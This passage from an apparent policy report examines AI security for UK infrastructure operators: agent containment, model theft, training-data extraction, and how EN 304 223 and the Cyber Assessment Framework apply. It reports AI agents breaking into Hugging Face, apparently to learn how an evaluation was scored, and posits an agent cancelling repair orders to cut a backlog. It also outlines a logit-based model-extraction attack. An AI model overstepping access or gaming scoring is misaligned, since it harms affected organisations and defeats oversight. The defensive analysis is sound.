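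**Shutdown** is the last resort, and the August advice is that "you should always be able to 'pull the plug'". Stopping the agent's process may not be enough, so the operator should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. A water company would need another way to handle repair orders while the agent is off, or its managers would hesitate to shut it down.

### Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

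No attacker planted the manual's sentence about closing work orders, and an agent can do damage even without a misleading document. If the water company tells its assistant to reduce the backlog of repair orders, the assistant could do so by cancelling them all. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC warns that agents can pursue goals in unintended ways when an organisation has not clearly defined the goals or how to achieve them.

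The NCSC therefore recommends writing down which activities are in scope, which "red lines" the agent must not cross, and when it should stop and ask. During long tasks, an agent's software may compress earlier parts of the record to make room for more. This can remove a constraint, so the operator may need to repeat important instructions. Even then, the agency says not to rely on prompts alone. Filters for malicious text don't help when an agent oversteps without an attacker, because there is no malicious text to find, but restricted permissions, approval and shutdown work the same way in either case.

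In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. In August, AISI published its own incident report on a test in which agents had open access to the internet. The accountancy body ICAEW reports in *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* that AISI identified human review and good security practice as critical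 to limiting the damage.

ICAEW adds that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. The Hugging Face incident suggests that human vigilance has limits. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and one person would need more than eight days without a break to spend ten seconds on each. People can review a few important actions, but software has to restrict the rest.

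These incidents are strong evidence that containment can fail even at companies that specialise in AI. They are weaker evidence about a maintenance assistant, because the agents were in security evaluations and many had been set to find ways into systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the intrusions this summer used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Ordinary access control would have stopped some of them. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable objects to calling such agents "rogue" because he thinks it deflects blame. He has a point, since people chose what the agents could reach.

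After an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data, UK minister Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that AI would breach Britain's own defences. He promised work on containing agent incidents and supporting those affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*. He also said the government would explore strengthening parts of the Bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

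### Using agents for defence

The same trade-off between usefulness and damage limits agents that defend a network. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, discusses this in *One does not simply defend agentically*, which the NCSC published on 21 September 2026. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker mainly needs to know whether an exploit works, while a defender also has to persuade colleagues that the response will not break anything they depend on.

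An AI agent at a water company might detect a connection from an unfamiliar address and block it within a second. If the address belonged to a contractor repairing a pumping station remotely, blocking it would cause an outage. Chismon concludes that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep up, which he calls an "inconvenient truth".

He proposes estimating how risky each defensive action is and automating the least risky ones first. These often involve advising a person instead of changing a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He also wants research into proving that an action is safe. For example, an AI system might analyse traffic logs to establish that a company knows every route its users connect by. Only then would it be safe to block all other routes automatically. Meanwhile, organisations have to keep improving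 their security in traditional ways instead of waiting for agents to protect them.

Chismon bases his case on how organisations work, and the incident figures do not yet support it. Martin notes that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Still, Chismon's caution seems right for infrastructure, where a mistaken block could interrupt a service as much as an attack could.

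### What EN 304 223 covers

ETSI's provisions don't mention agents, but its definition of an AI system includes systems that generate decisions, as agents clearly do. The table compares the standard with the controls above. Every provision in the table is a requirement ("shall").

| Control | Nearest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Permissions on other systems only as required, and risk-assessed (5.1.2-6) | Separate identities and short-lived credentials for agents |
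| Separating untrusted content | Checks and sanitisation of data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | Limits on what a system may do after reading untrusted text |
| Human approval | Technical measures where oversight is a risk control (5.1.4-3) | Any action that always needs approval |
| Sandboxing | Separate environments for development and tuning (5.2.2-3) | Isolation of a system in live use |
| Logging | Logs of system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | A duty to read the logs |
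| Shutdown | Incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5) | The ability to halt a system at once |

The provision on permissions is the most valuable of these for agents, and a company that applied it strictly would avoid much of the danger. But what it allows depends on how the company describes the system's function. If the function is "managing repair orders", the assistant needs the power to cancel them and therefore conforms. The provision also does not require the risk assessment to consider permissions together. Reading company files, reading outside web pages and making outgoing connections might each look acceptable alone, but the leak that Heaton describes needs all three.

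ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. An agent that cancels the backlog without being attacked falls outside this definition, though the requirement to withstand "AI system failure" could arguably cover it. Provision 5.2.5-4.1 recommends checking that a model's outputs do not give System Operators or End-users "unintended influence over the system". This is close to a test for prompt injection, but it does not cover the supplier who wrote the manual, who is neither an operator nor a user. ETSI also defines guardrails (rules that limit a system's behaviour), but mentions them only as something a Developer's documentation should include.

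David C maps his advice on prompt injection to the earlier ETSI specification, which has the same provisions as EN 304 223, so at least one senior official at the NCSC thinks the framework can accommodate prompt injection. The NCSC's May guidance, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, adds detail specific to agents. Its controls include managing third-party components, monitoring behaviour, threat modelling and planning for loss of control. The first three have close counterparts in EN 304 223, and an incident plan under the standard could easily include the fourth.

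An operator can therefore use the guidance to interpret the standard, but a supplier can conform to EN 304 223 without following any of it. Leaving network levels and credential lifetimes to guidance is defensible because good practice is still changing quickly. It is harder to defend leaving out a requirement that an operator be able to stop a system that acts on its own, since that requirement would not depend on any particular technology and would already have made sense in 2025.

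## Model theft and data extraction

An AI model usually keeps working after it is stolen, so its owner may not notice the theft. An attacker can copy the model's weights, reconstruct the model from its answers, or recover some of its training data.

| Loss | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Access to the weights file, or to a machine that holds it | The whole model, to run and study without limits |
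| Reconstruction (model extraction) | The ability to send many queries | An imitation of the model, or some facts about its design |
| Recovered training data | Queries, and ideally the weights as well | Evidence that a record was in the data, a rough picture of the data, or sometimes the exact text |

A company that sells a language model loses money if someone copies it, while a water company worries mainly that a thief will use its model to prepare another attack.

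### Studying a stolen detector

An attacker with a copy of a treatment plant's anomaly detector can test thousands of altered sensor readings on a private computer, without risking an alarm, and send the plant only those the copy didn't flag. The attacker still needs access to the control network to send them, and retraining the detector makes the copy less useful.

The copy may also reveal how the plant works. The detector in the Singapore water treatment experiments predicted the plant's next state from the previous 12 seconds. Someone who stole such a detector could feed its predictions back into it to produce a stream of readings that it would probably accept as normal.

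An attacker may not need to steal a plant's detector if the supplier sells the same product to any buyer. A version trained on another plant's readings would be a poorer guide to the target's detector, but inputs that fool one model often fool another.

### Security levels for weights

The most developed framework for preventing weight theft comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal the weights of an advanced model. Only five are specific to AI, and most of the others are familiar from espionage and computer crime, such as exploiting unpatched software, bribing an employee or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server.

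Weights are attractive to thieves because training a model is expensive but running it is cheap. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer could not monitor or restrict the stolen copy.

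RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop. The measures are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
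| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections |

RAND's security levels cover insider threats only from SL3 upwards, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. An operator that gives contractors access to its models should therefore aim for at least SL3.

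It is less clear whether a water company needs SL4. The NCSC links about three-quarters of attacks on UK infrastructure to states, which suggests it does. But a state wanting to cut off a town's water probably has easier options than stealing a detector. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can already penetrate and disrupt American infrastructure. SL3 seems a reasonable target for a plant's own detector, with higher levels for developers whose models many sectors depend on. RAND designed the levels for the most advanced models and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

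*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for AI companies that want to reach SL5, the highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Companies would have to keep model weights in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections, allow only approved and digitally signed code to run there, and physically limit how fast data can leave.

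Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also found that commercial AI chips do not meet SL5's requirements, partly because chipmakers do not try to defend against physical attacks. Their draft is mainly intended for a laboratory close to automating AI research, so it is a poor template for a water company.

In the US, IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the original framework from weights to design know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it. Some of this knowledge can leak in a brief conversation, so a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its technical lead.

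### What a bandwidth limit achieves

Large models are hard to steal quickly because their files are so big. If a language model has 70 billion parameters and stores each in 2 bytes, its weights take up 140 GB. The time needed to send them out is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours

At 10 KB/s, the same transfer takes about 162 days. The table also shows three smaller files that an attacker might want.

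| File | Size | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 10 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 39 hours | 162 days |
| The same model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 35 GB | 10 hours | 41 days |
| Adapter (a file of changes that fine-tunes an existing model) | 200 MB | 3 minutes | 6 hours |
| Small plant detector, 1 million parameters at 4 bytes each | 4 MB | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |

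A limit of 10 KB/s would still let people use the language model. At about six bytes per English word, it allows roughly 1,700 words per second, enough for 400 engineers each reading four words per second. But a provider with a million people reading at once would need about 24 MB/s, and at that speed an attacker could copy all 140 GB in just over an hour and a half. The limit therefore suits a model used inside one company much better than a popular public service. It does almost nothing to protect the small detector, which is probably the model that an attacker on a water company would most want.

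An intruder who controls the server could switch off a transfer limit set in software, which is presumably why RAND asks for hardware enforcement. The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. Under the SL5 draft, transfers above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, so staff would regularly carry weights between secure sites. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this requirement could make training one model across several locations infeasible.

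The limit mainly gives the company time to notice a theft, provided that someone is monitoring the connection. An intruder who uses the whole 10 KB/s for months will slow the service for everyone else, and one who takes only a tenth of it to avoid attention will need more than four years.

### Reconstructing a model from its answers

An attacker without access to a model's weights may still learn something about them through its API. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes recovering a complete layer from commercial language models by sending ordinary queries.

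Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It first turns the prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p), and then multiplies them by a table of weights, W:

z = W · g(p)

The list z has one score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Vocabularies are much larger than the hidden size, h. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192.

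In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden size of two, each answer is a point in three-dimensional space. The model computes every answer from only two numbers, so all the points lie on one plane. Someone who plotted enough answers would learn from the plane that the hidden size is two, without looking inside the model.

The attack does the same in thousands of dimensions. The attacker sends more than h random prompts, puts the lists of scores into a matrix, and counts how many independent directions the lists contain. Rounding errors add faint extra directions, so the attacker looks for the point where their strength drops sharply. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's hidden size. The same calculation recovers W, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

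Commercial APIs didn't show all the scores, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could push other tokens into the visible list by raising their scores, read their probabilities, correct for the increase, and repeat this across the vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues extracted all of W from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200 and estimated that extracting its full table would cost less than $2,000. They extracted the tables with OpenAI's prior approval and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

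This attack stole only a small part of the model. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, W would have 4,096 × 32,000 parameters, or about 131 million, less than 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues explain that methods for extracting complete networks do not scale to commercial language models, partly because these models take text as input and return results with limited precision.

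A small plant detector that takes sensor readings and returns a precise score may be easier to extract, because the earlier methods work by changing numerical inputs very slightly and measuring how the output changes. An attacker would need to send the detector many queries, so the company should expose its raw scores only to those who need them.

### Distillation

In distillation, the attacker sends a model many queries and trains another model, the "student", to give similar answers. The student's weights may look nothing like the original's. Distillation aims for what Carlini and colleagues call accuracy (performing as well as the original on some task) rather than fidelity (giving the same answer as the original to every input).

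AI companies reported large distillation campaigns in 2026. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month. Both claims come from the companies themselves, which compete with the firms they accused.

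Anthropic's figures suggest that limits on individual accounts provide little protection against a well-organised campaign. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which a busy engineer could easily send. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on queries from the same credentials, but an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. The provider has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of new customers asking very similar questions.

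Thiergart and colleagues count a protected model's outputs among the assets to secure, because others could use them for distillation. A closed laboratory can secure its model's outputs, but a company that sells access to a model has to give them to its customers. The company can make distillation slower and more expensive but cannot rule it out.

For infrastructure, a distilled copy matters mainly as a substitute on which an attacker can design adversarial inputs.

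### Recovering training data

A model can also reveal information about its training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in that data. It works because models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. The attacker gives the model a record x, measures the model's error L(x), and guesses that x was in the training data if the error is below a threshold.

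Suppose the water company has trained a model on its firewall settings, and an attacker has a list of 1,000 possible settings, of which 100 are real. If the test flags 60 per cent of the real settings and 5 per cent of the others, it flags 60 real settings and 45 others, so 57 per cent of the flagged settings are real. If only ten settings on the list are real, the test flags six of them and about 50 others, so only 11 per cent of the flagged settings are real. The attack is therefore more useful for confirming a strong suspicion than for searching blindly.

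Model inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to its training data. One method is to search for the input that makes the model most confident of a particular answer. For a detector, the result might be a typical pattern of pressures and valve positions during normal operation. It would probably resemble an average of many records more than any single one, but that could be enough for an attacker who wants to know what normal operation looks like.

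Language models can also memorise text from their training data and repeat it exactly. In Sotiropoulos's guide, a company running a chatbot warns staff not to upload classified documents because of this risk. A water company could reduce the risk by keeping network diagrams in a document store, with access rules for each user, instead of training a model on them. It could then delete a diagram without retraining a model. Prompt injection could still make an assistant leak whatever it can retrieve.

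Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee against membership inference. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the result much. For any two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and any set of possible results S:

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε = 1, a test that flags 5 per cent of records outside the training data can flag at most about 14 per cent of those inside it, since e × 5 ≈ 13.6. In the example with 100 real settings, fewer than a quarter of the attacker's guesses would then be right.

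The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare events such as the faults a pump model most needs to recognise. The guarantee also covers only single records, so it would not hide the plant's usual pumping schedule, which appears in thousands of them.

### Which provisions apply

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, addresses all three losses, but its provisions are stronger on copied weights than on the other two.

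| Loss | Main requirements ("shall") | Main recommendations ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Inventory of assets (5.2.1-1); proportionate protection for confidential weights (5.2.1-4.2); access control (5.2.2-1); secure disposal (5.5.1) | Analysis of logs (5.4.2-2) |
| Model extraction | Controls on APIs offered to outsiders, such as rate limits (5.2.2-2); logs of user actions (5.4.2-1) | Checks that outputs do not let users reverse engineer the model (5.2.5-4); analysis of logs (5.4.2-2) |
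| Recovered training data | Use that suits the sensitivity of the data (5.1.2-5); protection against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4); separate training environment (5.2.2-3) | Threat modelling that covers inversion and membership inference (5.1.3-1); the same checks on outputs (5.2.5-4) |

The inventory is useful because a company cannot protect a copy it has forgotten. Every backup is another copy to protect, so the recommendation that operators be able to restore a known good state conflicts somewhat with preventing theft. A water company should keep a few old versions of its detector, with the same access controls as the live one.

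"Proportionate" protection could mean anything from SL1 to SL5. The provision on confidential weights applies only to Developers. A water company that runs a supplier's model on its own servers still has general duties to secure its assets and control access, but the supplier would be wise to specify the protection in the contract. Sotiropoulos gives no separate measures for confidential weights and refers readers to his advice on sensitive data, which includes encryption, restricted access, and alerts when someone accesses the weights.

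His example of a rate limit, "X requests per minute per user", gives no value for X. No single figure would suit every service, and the distillation campaigns suggest that the figure matters less than whether the provider monitors queries across accounts. He also recommends tools that analyse behaviour and detect sudden spikes in repetitive queries. The requirement for API controls applies only to Developers with external customers or collaborators, so it would not cover an employee who queries the company's own detector.

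Checks on outputs are recommended but not required, although they often take little effort. Sotiropoulos suggests that a fraud-detection company replace exact scores with broad risk levels. A score between 0 and 999 can carry about 10 bits of information, while "low", "medium" or "high" carries at most 1.6, so an attacker would learn much less from each query. The company's analysts would also lose detail unless it kept the exact scores for them.

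Logging conflicts with privacy. Sotiropoulos advises chatbot operators to record the time and session of each use, and to avoid storing full prompts unless they are anonymised or necessary. An investigator could see from such logs that an account had sent 10,000 queries, but perhaps not whether the queries were an attempt at extraction.

The separate training environment also protects less than it appears to, because the finished model moves into live use with whatever it has memorised.

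ETSI's end-of-life deletion requirement does not mention model weights, but Sotiropoulos includes them in one of his examples. A retired detector is still valuable to an attacker if its replacement learned from similar data, so the company should delete the retired detector's weights along with its data.

### When the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, so secrecy cannot protect them. RAND excludes such models because securing individual copies after release has no value. Release is also hard to undo. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

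The UK government accepts in the Code that some provisions for Developers are "less applicable" to open-source models, and refers readers to the guide for details. The provision on confidential weights does not apply to weights that are already public. Sotiropoulos marks API rate limits as "Not applicable" because people who download a model can run it on their own computers.

He suggests other measures for a small organisation that releases a model:

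- use hashes to detect unauthorised changes to the published files
- publish a summary of the results of security tests
- give a contact address for reporting flaws and promise to respond within 48 hours
- advise customers on how to monitor their use of the model
- prohibit harmful uses in the licence
- securely delete training data, intermediate versions and unreleased models when development ends

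Most of these measures help honest users check that the model is genuine and learn about its flaws. They do little to stop an attacker from studying the model, and a criminal will ignore the licence. If someone finds a serious flaw, the developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the old one, so the operator has to watch for updates and install them.

An open-weight model can still be a sensible choice for infrastructure. A water company can run it on a network with no outside connection, so no queries go to a supplier, and its testers can attack the model with full knowledge of the weights. The company should assume that attackers have the same knowledge.

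A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own records becomes a Developer under the standard and has to protect the fine-tuned model in proportion to its sensitivity. Because the original weights are public, a thief needs only the company's adapter, which might be 200 MB, compared with 140 GB for the full model. Copying the adapter at 10 KB/s would take about six hours, so the company has to rely much more on access control than on a bandwidth limit.

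## How operators of essential services are made to manage AI risk

A regulator can fine a water company for failing to secure the systems its water supply relies on, including any AI systems, but it cannot fine the company simply for ignoring EN 304 223.

### Who the NIS Regulations cover

The NIS Regulations place duties on operators of essential services and on some digital service providers. A schedule to the Regulations sets size thresholds for each sector, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *NIS Directive and Regulations now in force* (2018). For example, a company that supplies drinking water to 200,000 or more people is automatically in scope. A regulator can also designate an operator below the threshold if an incident there could cause significant disruption. The regulator must consider an operator's objections before revoking its designation, under the part of the Regulations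 titled *Operators of essential services*.

The main regulators in England are:

| Sector | Regulator |
|---|---|
| Electricity and gas supply | Ofgem, jointly with the energy department |
| Drinking water | The environment department, through the Drinking Water Inspectorate |
| Health care | The Department of Health and Social Care |
| Aviation | The Civil Aviation Authority, jointly with the Department for Transport |
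| Rail, road and shipping | The Department for Transport |
| Digital infrastructure, such as internet exchanges | Ofcom |
| Cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces | The data protection regulator |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own regulators for some of these sectors. Banks and civil nuclear sites follow separate security rules.

The last row of the table may cover some AI suppliers. The Regulations, as in force since 25 May 2024 (vLex, *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, 2018), define a cloud computing service as one that gives access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A company that runs a large language model and charges customers for each query arguably fits this definition. A company that sells an AI model for pumps that customers install on their own servers does not, so its customers have to secure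 the model themselves.

### What the security duty requires

Regulation 10 of *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* requires operators to take "appropriate and proportionate technical and organisational measures" to manage risks to the systems on which their essential service relies. They must also take measures to prevent incidents and limit their impact, so that the service continues. Two further paragraphs of the regulation, reproduced in Prighter's *The security duties of operators of essential services*, require the measures to provide security appropriate to the risk, "having regard to the state of the art", and require operators to have regard to relevant guidance.

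A service can come to rely on an AI system even if the software stays the same. Suppose a water company's engineers inspect every pump on a fixed schedule and use an AI maintenance assistant only for a second opinion. The company could argue that its water supply does not rely on the assistant. That argument becomes very weak if the company later cancels the scheduled inspections and repairs only the pumps that the assistant flags.

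Because security measures need only be "proportionate", the company can spend less on securing an assistant that only answers questions than on one that can cancel repair orders. But the measures must also take account of the "state of the art", so those adequate in 2018 may not be adequate now. The NCSC has warned publicly about prompt injection, and ETSI has published a baseline for AI security, so an operator would struggle to claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

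To "have regard to" guidance means to consider it seriously, but a company can depart from it for a good reason. If it did so and an attacker then exploited an AI system, the company would have to explain to its regulator why its own measures were as good as those in the guidance. Latham & Watkins' *NIS Regulations need to know points* (2018) puts the maximum penalty at £17 million.

### How the Cyber Assessment Framework works

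Regulators need a way to decide whether an operator's measures are appropriate. Nearly all UK cyber regulators use the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), according to Health Business' *Cyber Assessment Framework updated in response to growing threat*. The current version is the NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, published in August 2025. It has several layers:

1. Four **objectives** cover managing security risk (A), protecting against attack (B), detecting security events (C) and minimising the impact of incidents (D).
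2. Fourteen **principles** divide up the objectives. Principle C1, for example, is security monitoring.
3. Forty-one **contributing outcomes** divide up the principles. Outcome C1.c is about generating alerts.
4. **Indicators of good practice** describe what an assessor would typically find at each grade.

Outcomes are graded "achieved", "partially achieved" or "not achieved", although nine have no middle grade. Under the indicators for C1.c, an organisation that monitors its logs infrequently has not achieved the outcome. Monitoring at regular intervals counts towards "partially achieved", and continuous monitoring in near real time counts towards "achieved".

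One indicator from the "not achieved" column is normally enough for that grade, while "achieved" normally requires every indicator in its column. A water company that monitored its logs continuously but never prioritised its alerts would therefore usually get "not achieved" for C1.c. An assessor can make an exception if an indicator does not apply and other measures meet the same need.

An organisation can assess itself, or a regulator or outside company can do it. The NCSC says the indicators should inform expert judgement and not serve as a checklist. This flexibility is useful for AI because an assessor can ask about a poisoned model even though no indicator mentions one, but the assessor has to know enough about AI to think of the question.

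The regulator decides whether an operator's 41 grades are good enough by setting a **profile**, a target grade for each outcome. Some targets might be "achieved", others "partially achieved", and a few "not applicable". The NCSC helps regulators work out profiles but cannot impose them. Regulators can also interpret an outcome for their own sector or add new outcomes and indicators.

NHS Digital's *Principle A2 Risk management* sets the health service's target for outcome A2.a, on the risk management process, at "partially achieved". It also extends the outcome to include data protection impact assessments, which the NCSC's version does not mention.

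### Where AI appears in version 4.0

Version 4.0 was a large revision. Hudson (2025), in *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) v4.0 Explained*, counts 108 new indicators, and the number of outcomes rose from 39 to 41, according to e2e-assure's *CAF 4.0*. The NCSC added outcomes on understanding attackers' methods (A2.b) and on secure software development (A4.b), and revised those on monitoring and threat hunting (searching for intruders that alarms have missed).

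Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government* also lists "improved coverage of AI-related cyber risks throughout the framework" among the changes. This is generous. The framework does not contain the term "artificial intelligence", and only a few of its indicators clearly apply to AI:

| Outcome | What the indicator requires | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A2.a Risk management process | Assess risks when introducing "new or emergent technologies" | Partially achieved and achieved |
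| A2.a Risk management process | Anticipate technological developments that someone could use to harm the organisation's systems | Achieved |
| B4.a Secure by design | Restrict automated decision-making technologies so that they cannot take actions that harm those systems | Achieved |
| B4.b Secure configuration | Understand how automated decision-making technologies operate, and be able to replicate their decisions | Achieved |

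FutureScot reports that version 4.0 added the indicators on anticipating developments and on restricting automated decisions, and confirms that the framework has no dedicated AI control. It does not mention the indicator on replicating decisions, which may be older.

Three of the four indicators apply only to the top grade. If a regulator sets "partially achieved" as the target for B4.a and B4.b, an operator can meet both targets without restricting its AI system or understanding how it works. The health service's target for A2.a requires a hospital to assess the risks of a new AI product, but not to anticipate how attackers might use AI. Regulators could easily fix this by setting higher targets for organisations that use AI agents.

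The restriction in B4.a is the framework's best safeguard against agents that exceed their instructions, because it applies whether or not an attacker is involved. However, it covers only harm to "network and information systems". This clearly includes shutting down a server. An agent that cancels repair orders mainly harms the pumps, although an assessor could argue that it has also corrupted the records in the repair-order system.

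The indicator in B4.b suits a traditional control program, whose rules an engineer can read. A pump model with fixed weights meets half of it, because its decisions can normally be replicated from the same readings but not fully explained. A language model run by a supplier fits the indicator less well still, because its output is usually partly random and the supplier may update it without notice. To have any chance of replicating a decision, the water company would need a record of the exact input, the model version and the settings.

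If assessors read this indicator strictly, most operators that use AI for decisions could not reach the top grade. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) says that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". Assessors would therefore probably accept a good understanding of when the model fails, though some might not.

Some general indicators may affect AI systems more than those written with automation in mind. Under both B4.a and B5.b (design for resilience), an operator normally gets "not achieved" if internet services such as browsing are accessible from the systems that support its essential function. If the water company installed an assistant that could fetch web pages on its pump-control network, it could fail both outcomes. To avoid this, it would have to keep the assistant on a separate business network or block its access to the web. Principle B2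 also requires an operator to verify and authorise "automated functions" that can access its systems, so an AI agent needs access controls, as an employee does.

Version 4.0 of the CAF does not affect an operator until its regulator adopts it. English councils use the CAF, although the NIS Regulations do not cover them. They planned to start moving to version 4.0 in September 2026, more than a year after the NCSC published it.

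### Matching EN 304 223 to the CAF

The NCSC designed the CAF to be compatible with existing standards, so an operator can cite conformity with EN 304 223 as evidence that it has achieved a CAF outcome. The pairings below come from a comparison of the two texts and have no official status.

| Subject | EN 304 223 | Closest CAF outcomes | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Checks on suppliers and components (5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7, 5.2.3-1) | A4.a, A4.b | Well; the CAF also covers subcontractors and suppliers' ownership |
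| File integrity | Hashes for model components (5.2.4-1.2) | A4.b, B4.b | Well, if the assessor treats a model as software |
| Inventory | List of AI assets (5.2.1-1) | A3.a | Well |
| Access control | Limited permissions and access reviews (5.1.2-6, 5.2.2-1) | B2.a, B2.c, B2.d | Well; the CAF adds multi-factor login |
| Input checks | Checks and sanitisation of data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | B4.a | Partly; the CAF covers "content-based attacks" but does not mention prompts |
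| Monitoring | Logs required, analysis only recommended (5.4.2-1, 5.4.2-2) | C1.a, C1.c, C1.d | The CAF is stricter |
| Response | Incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5) | D1.a, D1.b, D1.c | Well; the CAF adds exercises based on real incidents |
| Recovery | Restoring a known good state recommended (5.2.1-3.1) | B5.a, B5.c | The CAF is stricter |

The CAF fills two gaps in ETSI's standard, on log review and backup testing. An organisation that rarely reads its logs fails outcome C1.c, and even a "partially achieved" rating under B5.c requires tested backups. Outcome A1.a also expects one board member to have overall accountability for security, a role ETSI's standard does not include.

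Several of ETSI's AI provisions have no real counterpart in the CAF:

| Provision in EN 304 223 | Why the CAF does not cover it |
|---|---|
| Records of where public training data came from (5.2.4-2) | A4.b covers the provenance of software, but not of data |
| Evaluation of a model before use (5.2.3-3) | A2.c covers confidence in security measures, without mentioning a model's behaviour |
| Checks on what a model's outputs reveal (5.2.5-4) | B3 protects stored and transmitted data, but does not mention what a model has memorised |
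| Technical measures for human oversight (5.1.4-3) | B4.a restricts automated actions, but does not mention human approval |
| Monitoring of performance over time (5.4.2-4) | C1 looks for suspicious activity, and a model can lose accuracy without any |

A water company could meet its target for all 41 outcomes while using a poisoned anomaly detector. If its supplier had good security, the model file matched its hash, and the company controlled access carefully, an assessor who followed only the indicators would find nothing wrong.

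ETSI's provisions would make operators more likely to detect a backdoor but would not guarantee it, since an evaluation can also miss one. Regulators could add the five provisions in the second table to the CAF as indicators for operators that use AI. The NCSC allows such additions, so this would not require a new law.

### What sector regulators have issued

In the sectors compared here, the regulators have mostly responded to AI with guidance, while the binding rules remain general.

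| Sector | Binding rules | Guidance relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | NIS Regulations and licence conditions | Ofgem's good-practice guidance on AI |
| Civil nuclear | Site licences and nuclear security regulations | Policy papers, international principles and trial findings |
| Health | NIS Regulations, plus medical device law for some products | Risk assessment in a toolkit based on the CAF |
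| Finance | Operational resilience rules for firms and critical suppliers | Principles for managing the risk of models |

#### Energy

Ofgem published the second edition of its AI guidance in May 2026. Ofgem regards the existing rules as appropriate for AI and describes the guidance as good practice for companies to consider. If the guidance conflicts with the law or a licence, the law or licence prevails.

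The guidance is unusually clear about how a voluntary standard can gain force. Ofgem "may take adherence to standards and frameworks into account" when it assesses whether a company has met its legal obligations. A network operator that follows EN 304 223 could therefore cite its adherence to Ofgem after an incident, but the word "may" means it could not count on a lower penalty.

Ofgem's appendix on cyber security recommends the CAF and cites the technical specification ETSI TS 104 223 as an example of standards that "continue to be developed". ETSI had published the later EN 304 223, which has the same provisions, five months before the appendix, so a regulator's references can quickly become outdated.

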